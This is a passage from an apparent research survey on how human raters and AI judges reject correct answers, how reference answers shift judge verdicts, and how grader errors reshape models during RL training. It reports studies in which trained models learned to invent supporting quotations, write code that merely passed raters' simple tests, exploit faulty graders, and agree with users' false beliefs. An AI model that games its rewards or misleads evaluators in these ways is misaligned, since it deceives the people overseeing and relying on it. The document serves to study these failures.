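After training, the share of answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct hardly rose. On the stories, the trained models had learned to invent or select quotations that supported a wrong answer. On the programs, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that people tended to try.

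Other researchers later found serious problems in the code used for training on stories. The software cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens to its first few hundred, so the model usually couldn't have known the answer. The reward models never received the story. A model trained under these conditions can learn little except how to sound convincing.

These researchers then repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full story and used a newer model that reasoned before answering. This time, accuracy rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the tests on people, retrain the model for programs or try the specific reward model. The original team replied that many companies also cut long texts during training, and that withholding the story imitates raters who have no time to read it.

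The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It does less to weaken the evidence about people, because they accepted most of the wrong answers about stories when the arguments were good enough, regardless of how the model had learned to make them.

Wen and colleagues' four main measures don't include false rejection, but the table implies a lower limit for it in two cases. The overall error rate is an average of the false acceptance rate on wrong answers and the false rejection rate on correct ones, weighted by how common each kind of answer is. In the first and third rows, the overall rate before training is higher than the false acceptance rate, so the false rejection rate must have been higher still, above 42.9% for the stories and above 31.3% for the programs.

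These figures are approximate because Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and they counted a person who was 50% sure of an answer as rejecting it. The rates also may have nothing to do with surprise, since someone who can't finish reading a long story in three minutes will reject many correct answers just by guessing.

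### Expert and lay raters

Specialists might reject fewer correct answers, because fewer would surprise them. Developers have started to use specialists for some of this work. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a newer dataset of 40,476 comparisons, uses them for science and mathematics, programming, and languages other than English. Its raters agreed closely, but they may have shared mistaken beliefs.

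Bai and colleagues agreed with their crowdworkers about which answer was more helpful or more harmful only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and there was no answer key to show which group was right. Hosking and colleagues' comparison is more informative because they checked the facts, but they report only the total number of errors each group found, not how many correct answers the crowdworkers marked wrong.

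Expert judgements aren't a perfect answer key either, as the hurried specialists in *DeepFact* showed. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news reporting, found that experts often disagreed about whether claims were factual. It also compared an AI judge with the experts, and the judge appeared to reject too many true claims. A professional fact-checker then reviewed over 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was open to real doubt. For example, the experts had accepted a claim that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. A study of human raters could also count correct rejections as mistakes if its answer key came from quick expert opinions.

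Research on how often raters reject correct answers seems scarce, and most work on human ratings measures how often raters accept wrong ones. None of these studies took answers known to be correct, recorded how surprising each rater found them, and counted how many the rater rejected. Sharma and colleagues' work on misconceptions comes closest, but it measured surprise for a language model instead of the raters.

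## How AI judges grade against their own knowledge

Researchers rarely know what a human rater believed before reading an answer, but they can find out what an AI judge believes by having it answer the question before it grades someone else's answer. They can also repeat the grading with and without a reference answer while keeping everything else the same. These experiments come closer than those on human raters to showing how an evaluator treats correct answers it doesn't believe.

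### What a reference answer changes

An AI judge's prompt contains the question, the answer to grade, and instructions about the form of the verdict. If the prompt also includes a reference answer, sometimes with a rule about how close a number has to be, the judge only has to decide whether the two answers agree. Without a reference answer, it usually has to rely on what it learned in training.

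In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) measured how much this matters on questions about perovskite solar cells, a newer alternative to silicon cells. A program computed the correct answers to 755 questions from a database of 45,441 devices. Some asked for the median efficiency of a group of cells or the number of papers that met some condition. Six systems built on the same small language model gave 4,530 answers, and 20.4% were correct. The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, a current Anthropic model, and two small Qwen3 models that run on a single graphics card.

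| Judge | Reference answer | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 30.7% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 16.6% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 41.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 7.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 22.4% | 58.0% |

Even Opus, a strong current judge, rejected almost a third of the correct answers when it had no reference. Han and colleagues also gave it up to eight passages per question that the answering systems had retrieved. This hardly helped. It still rejected 33.2% of correct answers and accepted 8.9% of wrong ones, because eight passages aren't enough to work out a median across hundreds of papers.

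Opus was right in 92% of its rejections. It rejected about 3,200 wrong answers and about 280 of the roughly 920 correct ones. Han and colleagues did not measure which correct answers were surprising to Opus, so the 30.7% of correct answers it rejected includes some that it had no means of confirming.

A judge's total can also be close to correct when its individual verdicts are poor. With the passages, Opus marked 20.8% of the answers correct, close to the true 20.4%, but only because its false acceptances happened to offset its false rejections.

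*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar gain from references on a different task. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct answers and on wrong ones. Guessing scores 0.5. A judge scored 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge, and 0.919 with a reference answer. Part of the last gain came from easy matching, since correct answers largely repeated the reference.

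A reference can do harm when many different answers are acceptable, because a judge may treat any departure from it as a mistake. In the same study, a judge checking summaries marked more of the correct sentences as wrong when it had a reference summary. The evidence is weak, because the increase was within the range of chance under one of the two scoring methods.

### Questions the judge gets wrong

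If judges without a reference answer grade against their own beliefs, they should do worst on questions where those beliefs are wrong. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Six language models answered 200 questions, 40 in mathematics and reasoning and 160 in business and finance. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each answer, using solutions that people had written or corrected. Five of the models then served as judges.

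Krumdick and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the analysts using Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table gives the figures for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, when it graded one answer at a time.

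| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

If the judge and the analysts each marked half of the answers correct, a kappa of 0.46 would mean they agreed 73% of the time, and 0.16 would mean 58%. All five judges agreed less with the analysts on questions that the judges themselves had answered wrong.

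The human reference raised GPT-4o's agreement on the questions it could not answer to 0.81, higher than on the questions it could. Those questions were therefore not harder to grade once the judge had the answer.

The middle column comes closest to showing a judge using its own belief as the answer key. The effect is clearer in a second task, where the judge chose the better of two answers. Giving GPT-4o its own answer as a reference raised kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others. Developers sometimes ask a judge to work out its own answer before it grades, and this result suggests that doing so makes its grading worse when that answer is wrong.

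Kappa combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the judges rejected. But Krumdick and colleagues found that the judges rejected many more correct answers when given a wrong reference. A completely unrelated reference did not have this effect, presumably because the judges could detect that it was irrelevant to the question.

Wrong references also occur outside experiments. The 40 mathematics and reasoning questions came from MT-Bench, a widely used test. GPT-4 had written the reference answers, and 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as zero when it is 3, so a judge that followed it would have marked the correct answer wrong. Some judges identified a reference as wrong and still graded the answer correctly.

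### When the reference contradicts the judge

A judge that overrules a reference is useful only when the reference is bad. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, deliberately gave judges false references to study how often the judges overruled them.

The questions came from four public datasets: two of general knowledge, one of school science, and FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. Each question had a true reference and a false one, with a sentence-length answer to match each, giving four combinations of reference and answer. Thirteen models acted as judges. A judge that follows its instructions should accept any answer that matches the reference supplied, even if the reference is false.

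Lee and colleagues chose the false references in several ways. In a random swap, they used the answer to another question of the same type, which changed the number of University of California campuses from 10 to 126. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 made up a wrong answer that sounded reasonable, for example that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes.

The judges did well with true references but often badly with false ones. On science questions with random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The last two columns below split the results with false references by the judge's two tasks.

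| Judge | Accuracy, true reference | Accuracy, false reference | Accepted the answer that matched the false reference | Rejected the true answer, as instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

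GPT-4o behaved as if an answer had to both match the reference and fit its own knowledge. When the reference was false, it rejected most answers that matched it and most true answers. The small reasoning model behaved as if meeting either condition was enough. It usually accepted the answer that matched the false reference, but it also accepted the true answer 76% of the time. The two models had similar accuracy, but only GPT-4o's behavior could lead a judge to reject a correct answer that it disbelieves.

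The drop was much larger for absurd references than for plausible ones. On science questions, GPT-4o lost 48.7 points when references were swapped at random and 22.0 when they were swapped for plausible ones. Judges also resisted false references more when they named famous people, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, than when they named obscure people.

Better instructions helped only a little. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced the loss on random science swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one, and in all 50 the judge had overridden the reference with its own knowledge. One reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge wrote that the reference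 was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan.

Shere Khan is the right answer. In these experiments, judges departed from their instructions because of what they believe, but the answers they rejected were false. The results therefore don't show that judges reject true answers. It was also reasonable to doubt the key, because real answer keys contain errors, as MT-Bench's did, and "Bing Russell" is far more likely to be a clerical error than a fact about Mowgli. The departure still matters to a developer who wants the judge to apply the key as given, for example when the key includes a deliberately fictional fact.

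Lee and colleagues' results for newer models point against their conclusion that more capable models don't avoid the problem. They base that conclusion mainly on size, since some larger models did worse than smaller ones in the same family. But GPT-5, which is more than a year old, never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap, while GPT-4o lost between 8.4 and 48.7. On random science swaps, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model lost 49.3 points and its reasoning version lost 13.8. Extra size may not help by itself, but the differences between GPT-5 and GPT-4o evidently do.

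### True answers that the judge wouldn't have given

In another version of the experiment, Lee and colleagues selected questions where the judge's own answer differed from the true reference, and used the judge's answer as the false reference. The gap in accuracy between true and false references then almost disappeared. They take this as evidence that judges follow a reference reliably when it agrees with the judges' own beliefs.

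The result also implies that a judge usually follows the reference even when it would have answered differently, and this implication is more relevant to false rejection. On these questions, judges did about equally well whether the reference was the true answer, which contradicted their own, or their own answer. If contradiction alone made judges ignore a reference, they would have done much worse with the true one.

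Lee and colleagues don't report how often a judge rejects a correct answer that differs from its own, but their other figures set an upper limit. GPT-4o's own answer differed from the true reference on 200 of the 452 FreshQA questions. When given the true reference, it rejected only about 14 of the 452 matching answers. All 14 could be among those 200, so it rejected at most 7% of the correct answers that differed from its own. The same calculation gives a limit of 9% on the science questions, and 11% and 16% on the two general knowledge datasets. GPT-5's own answer differed from the reference on 115 FreshQA questions, but it still accepted every correct answer.

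This is reassuring about judges that have a correct reference, but it mostly covers mild disagreement. Models tend to get questions wrong when they know little about the subject, so many of these judges probably weren't confident in their own answers. Some may only have phrased the answer differently. The absurd references show how a judge like GPT-4o behaves when it is sure, and it might treat a true answer the same way if that answer seemed just as absurd.

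Events after a judge's training ended should be the clearest examples of true answers that contradict its knowledge. The GPT-4o version in these experiments dates from August 2024 and the FreshQA answers from August 2025, so some of the 200 disagreements probably arose because the facts had changed. Judges handled such changes well when they had a reference. The gap in their performance between true and false references was smallest for the facts that change fastest, perhaps because the models had learned that their knowledge of these facts goes out of date.

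A judge has more trouble grading without a reference answer. *LLMLagBench* (2025) locates the end of a model's training by asking about successively later events, and another model scores the answers. One question asks when the boxer George Foreman died (21 March 2025). A model trained before then may reply that he is still alive, and the scoring model may accept this because it sounds reasonable. The test's developers occasionally saw full marks go to a model that could not have known the answer.

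That is a false acceptance, but the same outdated belief would also make a judge less likely to accept the correct date. A careful judge could avoid the mistake, because people rarely ask when a living person died, so the question is evidence that Foreman had died. A researcher could measure the false rejections by giving judges true statements, without references, about events before and after the end of their training, and comparing how many they rejected from each period. The researcher would also need false statements about both periods, since a judge with no information about recent months might reject every statement about them.

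Yue and Vance made a similar comparison using old facts instead of new ones. Their judges graded other models' answers about capital cities without a reference answer. At one level of strictness, the judges accepted 54% to 92% of correct answers about present-day states, but only 13% to 45% of those about states that no longer exist. One judge rejected 46% of one model's correct answers about present-day states and 84% of those about former states.

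The judges rejected many correct answers, mostly to one kind of question, but their doubt may have been no greater than the odds justified. If the models usually got the capitals of former states wrong, a judge that couldn't tell which answers were right should doubt nearly all of them. The judges may also have lacked knowledge of these states, rather than held beliefs that the correct answers contradicted. Yue and Vance's judges returned probabilities, so one could compare those with how often the answers were right to check whether the judges doubted them more than the odds justified.

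### Arguments for views the judge rejects

Judges' beliefs can also affect how they grade writing for qualities other than truth. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, built a set of 27,756 persuasive arguments on matters of opinion, harmful claims and misinformation, and varied which side each argument took. They asked judges to rate how persuasive the arguments were.

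The judges gave higher scores to positions that agreed with their training. A bare assertion of such a position could score higher than a well-made argument against it, even when the judge was told to consider only the rhetoric. Zahraei and colleagues sorted the failures into three types, and in 88% of the failures the judge had raised a score because it agreed with the claim. They found the same tendency when judges graded essays and debates.

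This closely resembles Evans's experiments, in which students judging whether a conclusion followed were swayed by whether they believed it. A bare assertion contains no argument, so a judge that rates one above a good argument is doing more than settling a close call in favour of the more likely side. An evaluator who lets belief in a claim raise or lower the score for its argument, and then uses that score to help decide whether the claim is true, counts the belief twice.

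In most of the failures, the judge scored views it approved of too high rather than scoring views it rejected too low. But when a judge compares two texts, either error can make a good argument for a surprising truth lose to a weak argument for a common belief.

### Unusual images

Images can also look wrong because they are unusual. Developers of image generators use automatic measures to score how well an image fits the request. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tested whether these measures prefer typical images, even when those images are wrong.

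Each pair of images contains an unusual one that meets the request and a typical one that gets a single detail wrong, such as the number, colour or position of something in the scene. For example, one request describes an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat, a much more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. The pairs cover animals, objects and people.

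Roy and colleagues compared the measures with human choices on 900 pairs of images. People picked the correct image 91% of the time for animals, 86% for people and 82% for objects. GPT-5, which scored each image for correctness, gave the correct one the higher score in 56%, 51% and 54% of pairs. CLIPScore, an older measure of how closely an image matches a text, did so in only 25%, 28% and 32%.

The figures for GPT-5 probably overstate its preference for typical images, because Roy and colleagues counted a tie as a failure, and a judge that overlooks the extra branch may well give both images full marks. CLIPScore's results are harder to explain this way, since it should have been right about half the time if it had merely overlooked the detail. It chose the typical image in roughly 70% of the pairs or more, which suggests that it scored the cat itself higher than the cockroach, even though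 the request asked only for an animal.

Training can largely remove this fault. Roy and colleagues trained a small model on similar pairs, and it chose the correct image in 91% to 98% of cases, though the test used the same kind of pairs as the training.

### Familiar wording

Human raters mildly prefer typical text, and AI judges might do the same. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues in which AI judges gave higher scores than people did to text the judges found easy to predict. Earlier researchers had noticed that models favour their own writing. Wataoka and colleagues explained this as a preference for predictable text, whoever wrote it, because a model can easily predict its own writing.

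Nik Khah and Bahreini asked whether training strengthens AI judges' preference for predictable writing, since training on example answers and people's preferences makes a model's own writing more predictable. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through each stage of training. At every stage, the models wrote very short stories in response to ten prompts and judged pairs of stories written by the other family.

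For each judge, they fitted the formula

p = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

where p is the probability that the judge chooses one story over the other. Surprise here means the average negative logarithm of the probability that a base model gives each word or part of a word, so a predictable story scores low. If b is negative, the judge prefers predictable stories of the same length.

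Training made the stories more predictable, as expected, but barely changed the judging. Zephyr's stories became 24% to 25% less surprising, and OLMo-2's 7% to 9% less, as measured by a model from the other family. When the judges were asked which story was better, OLMo-2's b went from −0.057 before training to −0.069 at the end, while Zephyr's moved the other way, from 0.024 to 0.076. A typical pair of stories differed in surprise by about 0.4, so the final OLMo-2 judge was only about three percentage points more likely to choose the more predictable one. The estimates are rough because there were only ten prompts, but training probably added less than three points to this preference on a typical pair.

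This result doesn't contradict Wataoka and colleagues. A judge can learn to favor predictable text from its original training on ordinary writing, and the OLMo-2 base model already favored it slightly. The models in both families are also small by current standards. The experiment does weaken the fear that each round of training on people's preferences makes a judge favor conventional text noticeably more.

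The trained judges had trouble judging which story was more *creative*. One of them chose a version with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time, though all the judges could tell the two apart when asked which was better.

Neither study measures false rejection, because a story has no correct answer. A fair test would write correct answers to factual questions in both common and unusual wording, then check whether a judge without a reference answer rejected the unusual versions more often.

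### Judges that accept too much

Much recent work reports that judges are too generous when they have no reference answer. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to give credit for wrong answers. Adding information from a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human judgements on a sample. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on answers to 5,000 prompts. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale because most answers look good when a judge sees them alone.

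In Han and colleagues' results, some judges accepted wrong answers much more readily than others. Without a reference, the two small judges accepted about half of the wrong answers, which led both to give first place to the system that looked nothing up and was right only 4.2% of the time. Opus was much stricter. It accepted only 6% to 11% of the wrong answers from systems that searched the text of papers, but 46.6% of those from a system that queried the database directly. A faulty query on real data can produce a wrong answer that looks like a proper result.

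When given a reference answer, some AI judges tend to be strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, compared an AI judge's verdicts with those of people who had the official answers. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that the people accepted and accepted about 3% of those they rejected. Some of the disputed answers were factually consistent with the law but left out detail, so these rejections come from a demanding standard of completeness rather than disbelief.

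A lenient judge can still reject surprising correct answers. On a signal detection measure of how well a judge separates correct from wrong answers, Opus scored about 1.7 on solar cell questions without a reference, while Qwen3-14B scored only 0.3. A judge that separates them so poorly makes many errors wherever it sets its threshold, and Qwen3-14B rejected 41% of the correct answers and accepted 46% of the wrong ones. Lowering the threshold for every answer would lead it to accept some surprising correct answers, but also more plausible wrong ones. A judge can also be lenient on average because it finds most answers plausible, yet still be strict with the few it doesn't.

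### Different judges, the same mistakes

AI judges tend to fail on the same answers, so a developer who asks a second judge may not catch the first one's false rejections. Similarly, the same abstracts tended to be hard for the different models in Luo's neuroscience test.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares three language-model judges with another kind of grading model on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. On the 92 cases the grading model got wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent. Some of these shared errors may instead be mistakes in the human labels, which are sometimes wrong when all four graders disagree with them.

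Yue and Vance studied correct answers that judges rejected, using four judges from four laboratories and PopQA, a general knowledge dataset that Lee and colleagues also used. Of the correct answers that any one judge rejected, 76% to 88% were also rejected by at least two of the other three. Judges deciding independently would overlap by 76% only if each rejected about two-thirds of all correct answers, and by 88% only if each rejected more than three-quarters. Unless the judges rejected that many, they must have shared many of the same doubts, even though different companies had trained them. A developer who sent a wrongly rejected answer to the other judges would usually see most of them reject it too.

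## What a model learns from a grader's doubts

Wrongly rejecting an answer from a finished model lowers the model's score. During training, the judge's verdict is used as a reward, so the same mistake changes how the model answers later. The change may be limited to that question or spread to questions that no grader has seen.

### From a rejection to a changed answer

Many developers now train models with a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers each question several times, and each answer gets an advantage:

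advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model is asked eight times for the capital of the Roman Republic and answers "Rome" six times and "I don't know" twice. An accepted answer earns 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. If the grader accepts "Rome", that answer has an advantage of 0.58 and "I don't know" has −1.73. If the grader rejects "Rome", the advantages become −0.58 and 1.73, and training pushes the model away from the right answer.

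If the model had said "Rome" all eight times, rejecting that answer would have had no direct effect, because equal rewards make every advantage zero. In mathematics, false rejections do much of their damage by removing the training signal in this way. Developers there often use a program that compares the model's final answer with a reference answer by fixed rules. Such a program has no beliefs, but its mistakes still show how false rejections affect training.

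Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 answers that one widely used checker had rejected and gave them to two larger language models along with the reference answers. Both models judged 38.5% of the answers correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found only one mistake. Most of the checker's errors came from differences in wording, layout and notation, for example when one answer was an interval and the other an inequality.

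Xu and colleagues then trained a model on 5,000 hard problems, with eight attempts at each. Early in training, the checker found no correct attempt for 50% of the problems, when the true figure was about 35%. So on about 15% of the problems, the model had found the answer at least once and learned nothing from it.

To fix this, they trained a small language model to recheck each rejected answer. The average score on four tests rose from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of that gain came from a test they built from hard-to-check answers, where the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. On the other three tests, the average rose by only 0.2 points, or 1.6 points for a model already specialised in mathematics. The same rule-based checker marked those three tests, so it may have missed some of the improvement.

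These false rejections mostly slowed learning down. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of grading errors in training and concluded that the pattern of the errors matters more than their number. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this by teaching small models to add and subtract decimals with deliberately faulty graders. One grader rejected correct answers that contained a common marker for displayed formulas. The models learned to leave the marker out and ended up about as accurate as models with a sound grader. False acceptances could be far worse. When a grader accepted anything containing the word "python", the models learned to write useless code, and accuracy ended near zero.

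A model can leave out a marker and still give the right answer. But if a grader doubts answers about a whole subject, the model can avoid rejection only by giving a different answer or none.

### Twelve answers about former states

Yue and Vance studied this kind of doubt in 814 training runs with two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Runs normally used 750 short factual questions and the same rewards as the Rome example, so answering is worthwhile only if the grader is more likely than not to accept the answer.

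When judges accepted any answer to which they gave at least a 0.5 probability of being correct, they accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to say "I don't know". Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold. In the strictest setting, they raised it until a judge accepted only 35% of the answers the model gave before training. For one judge grading Llama, this took a threshold of 0.98. That judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, so the answer earned no reward.

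The odds didn't justify this, because under these rewards "I don't know" is the better reply only when an answer is less than 50% likely to be right. Yue and Vance's error rates imply that about 74% of the answers this judge rejected were right. On a separate set of trivia questions, the judge could itself answer 67% of the questions on which it had rejected a correct answer from Llama, so it didn't usually hold a contrary belief. The extra penalty came from the threshold, which turned slight doubts into rejections. The judge had more of these doubts about some subjects than others.

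Former states were one such subject. Seventeen of the training questions asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists. Llama answered twelve correctly, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. Yue and Vance then tested the trained model on 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama had correctly named 187 of the former capitals and all 65 current ones. Afterwards, it replied "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 but only 1% of the 65. It no longer named the capital of the Roman Empire, Yugoslavia or South Vietnam, but it still named Astana for Kazakhstan.

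To test whether those few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections into a fixed list and changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers. They did this at the strict setting and, for Llama, also at a milder one where the grader accepted as many answers as an answer key would. The table shows how many former capitals each model had known but then refused to give.

| Rejected out of twelve | Llama, strict | Qwen, strict | Llama, milder |
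|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% | 5% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% | not tested |
| 8 | 91% | 81% | not tested |
| 12 | 97% | 76% | 90% |

Each figure averages only two or three runs, but the effect is too large to be due to chance. At the milder setting, the three runs with all twelve answers accepted lost 0%, 1% and 13% of the capitals, and the three with all twelve rejected lost 79%, 93% and 100%.

Strictness alone explains part of the loss. Yue and Vance took an answer key and added random rejections until the models trained with it said "I don't know" as often as those trained by the strict judges. Llama then refused 50% of the former capitals and Qwen 19%, compared with 2% and none when the key was unaltered. Llama refused 89% to 98% with the four strict judges, and Qwen refused 53% to 82%. At the milder setting, Llama lost 42% and 38% of the capitals with two of the judges, compared with 4%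 to 5% with equally strict random rejections. It lost 3% and 7% with the other two judges.

The models could still name most of the capitals they had refused to name after training with the strict judges. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 95% of those capitals and Qwen for 90%.

### What spreads to new questions

Verdicts on single answers hardly carried over to new questions. On the training questions, a judge rewarded wrong answers from the model it trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. Correct verdicts carried over no better. A model trained by a grader that knew the answers got only about one more new question in a hundred right than a model graded by its own votes.

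Yue and Vance's explanation is that the grader is absent when the model gets a new question, so the model can use only its own confidence and whatever it can infer from the question. It can apply a lesson such as "answering questions about former states isn't rewarded" to a question about Yugoslavia, but not the fact that Rome was rejected.

A rule like that is closer to yes-or-no than the judge's own doubts. The judge rejected 84% of correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The Llama model trained with that judge refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

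The same thing happened with questions asking which country a place is in, another subject on which the strict judges had often rejected correct answers. On new questions of this kind that Llama had answered confidently and correctly, the models these judges trained refused 83%, compared with 42% for models trained with random rejections and 3% for models trained with an answer key.

Adding judges didn't help, because they doubted the same answers. Yue and Vance trained models on the majority vote of five judges, which told right answers from wrong ones better than any single judge. At the strict setting, the vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. The Llama model refused 95% of the former capitals it had known, and the Qwen model refused 85%. A more lenient vote would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance did not train a model with it.

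### Why ordinary scores miss the loss

A developer would normally track how often a model is right and how often it says "I don't know". Neither rate shows that the models withheld capitals they knew. Across all the new questions, models trained by strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, and models trained with random rejections withheld 26.6. The judges' doubts changed which answers the models withheld but had little effect on how many.

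The lost subject, former capitals, is also too small to stand out in the regular test. Only 11 of its 750 questions asked for a former capital that Llama knew. Refusing all 11 would lose half a point each and lower the score by 0.7 on a scale of 100. In the milder experiment with hand-set verdicts, the models that refused 5% of questions about former capitals said "I don't know" to 8% of the regular test questions. Those that refused 90% did so for 6%, so only a breakdown by subject would have exposed the difference.

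### A model graded by its own votes

Yue and Vance avoided most of the loss by removing the judge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the model. If at least 20 agreed, the shared answer became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Models trained this way scored on average within 0.2 points of models trained with a real answer key. Llama refused only 11% of the questions about former capitals, and Qwen only 9%.

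This works because the models were consistent about most of these capitals. Llama's own vote rejected none of the twelve training answers, and Qwen's rejected one. The problem returned when all 32 samples had to agree. That stricter vote rejected five of the twelve answers for Llama and four for Qwen, and Llama refused 59% of the former capitals and Qwen 24%.

The vote also depends on the model's confidence roughly matching its accuracy. On one set of trivia questions, Qwen was so overconfident that its answers were right half the time only when 29 of 32 samples agreed. A cutoff of 20 therefore rewarded many wrong answers, and the model trained with that cutoff scored 3.4 points below one trained with the answer key. Finding a better cutoff requires some questions with known answers.

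It is also unsafe to let a model keep voting as training changes it. Gupta and Joshi describe a longer run of this kind in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Yue and Vance fixed the votes before training and stopped after 120 steps.

Another solution is to use a much stronger judge. Neither model lost any capitals when Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded without a reference answer at its ordinary threshold. The models also lost almost none with the small judges at their ordinary threshold, but they kept giving wrong answers. The problem therefore arises when a developer has to make a weak judge strict.

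It isn't clear how far the finding extends beyond short factual questions and models of this size. Three smaller models showed the same effect more weakly. Yue and Vance also tried to extend the work to open-ended requests, both harmless and harmful, that a model could refuse. The judges' rejections of harmless answers didn't cluster in any category, so there was no pattern for a model to learn, and Yue and Vance didn't train any models for this part of the work.

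False rejections can do harm even when they don't cluster. On another set of questions, grading by the answer key marked 37% to 39% of the right answers wrong, mostly because the key listed too few acceptable wordings. Llama learned to say "I don't know" to 70% of new questions of every kind. Four of six Qwen runs gave that answer to every question, and those models had also lost knowledge. When forced to answer, they were right 4% of the time, down from 26% before training.

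### How training amplifies agreement

Yue and Vance's models could always answer "I don't know", but a chatbot that loses marks for correcting its users has a more attractive option, which is to agree with them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and each possible answer either agrees with it or corrects it. Let r be an answer's reward and k the strength of training. As in the calculation for typical text, ideal training makes an answer's new probability proportional to its original probability times e^(kr). The probability of agreeing then changes by

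p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀)

Here p is the probability of agreeing before training, m₁ is the average of e^(kr) over agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average over correcting ones. Agreement rises exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀, meaning agreeing answers are over-represented among those with high rewards.

Suppose the untrained model agrees 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. With k = 1, training raises agreement to 40%, and with k = 3 to 83%. If the untrained model never agrees, p is zero and training changes nothing. Training can therefore do much more harm to a model that is uncertain about the facts than to one that is confident in them.

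When training is weak, the condition is simply that agreeing answers have the higher average reward. When training is strong, a few answers with very high rewards can determine whether agreement rises. Suppose all corrections score 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −1 and the other 10% score 4. Agreeing answers then average −0.5, so weak training reduces agreement. But with k = 1, m₁ is about 5.8 and m₀ is 1, so agreement rises.

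The gap in reward comes from the raters. Let P be the probability that raters prefer a particular agreeing answer to a particular correction. If the reward model's formula fits the raters' choices, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when

average of log(P / (1 − P)) > 0

over all such pairs. A simple majority for agreement isn't enough. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they choose agreement 54% of the time overall. The average of the logarithms is still slightly negative, because one overwhelmingly good correction outweighs nine mild preferences.

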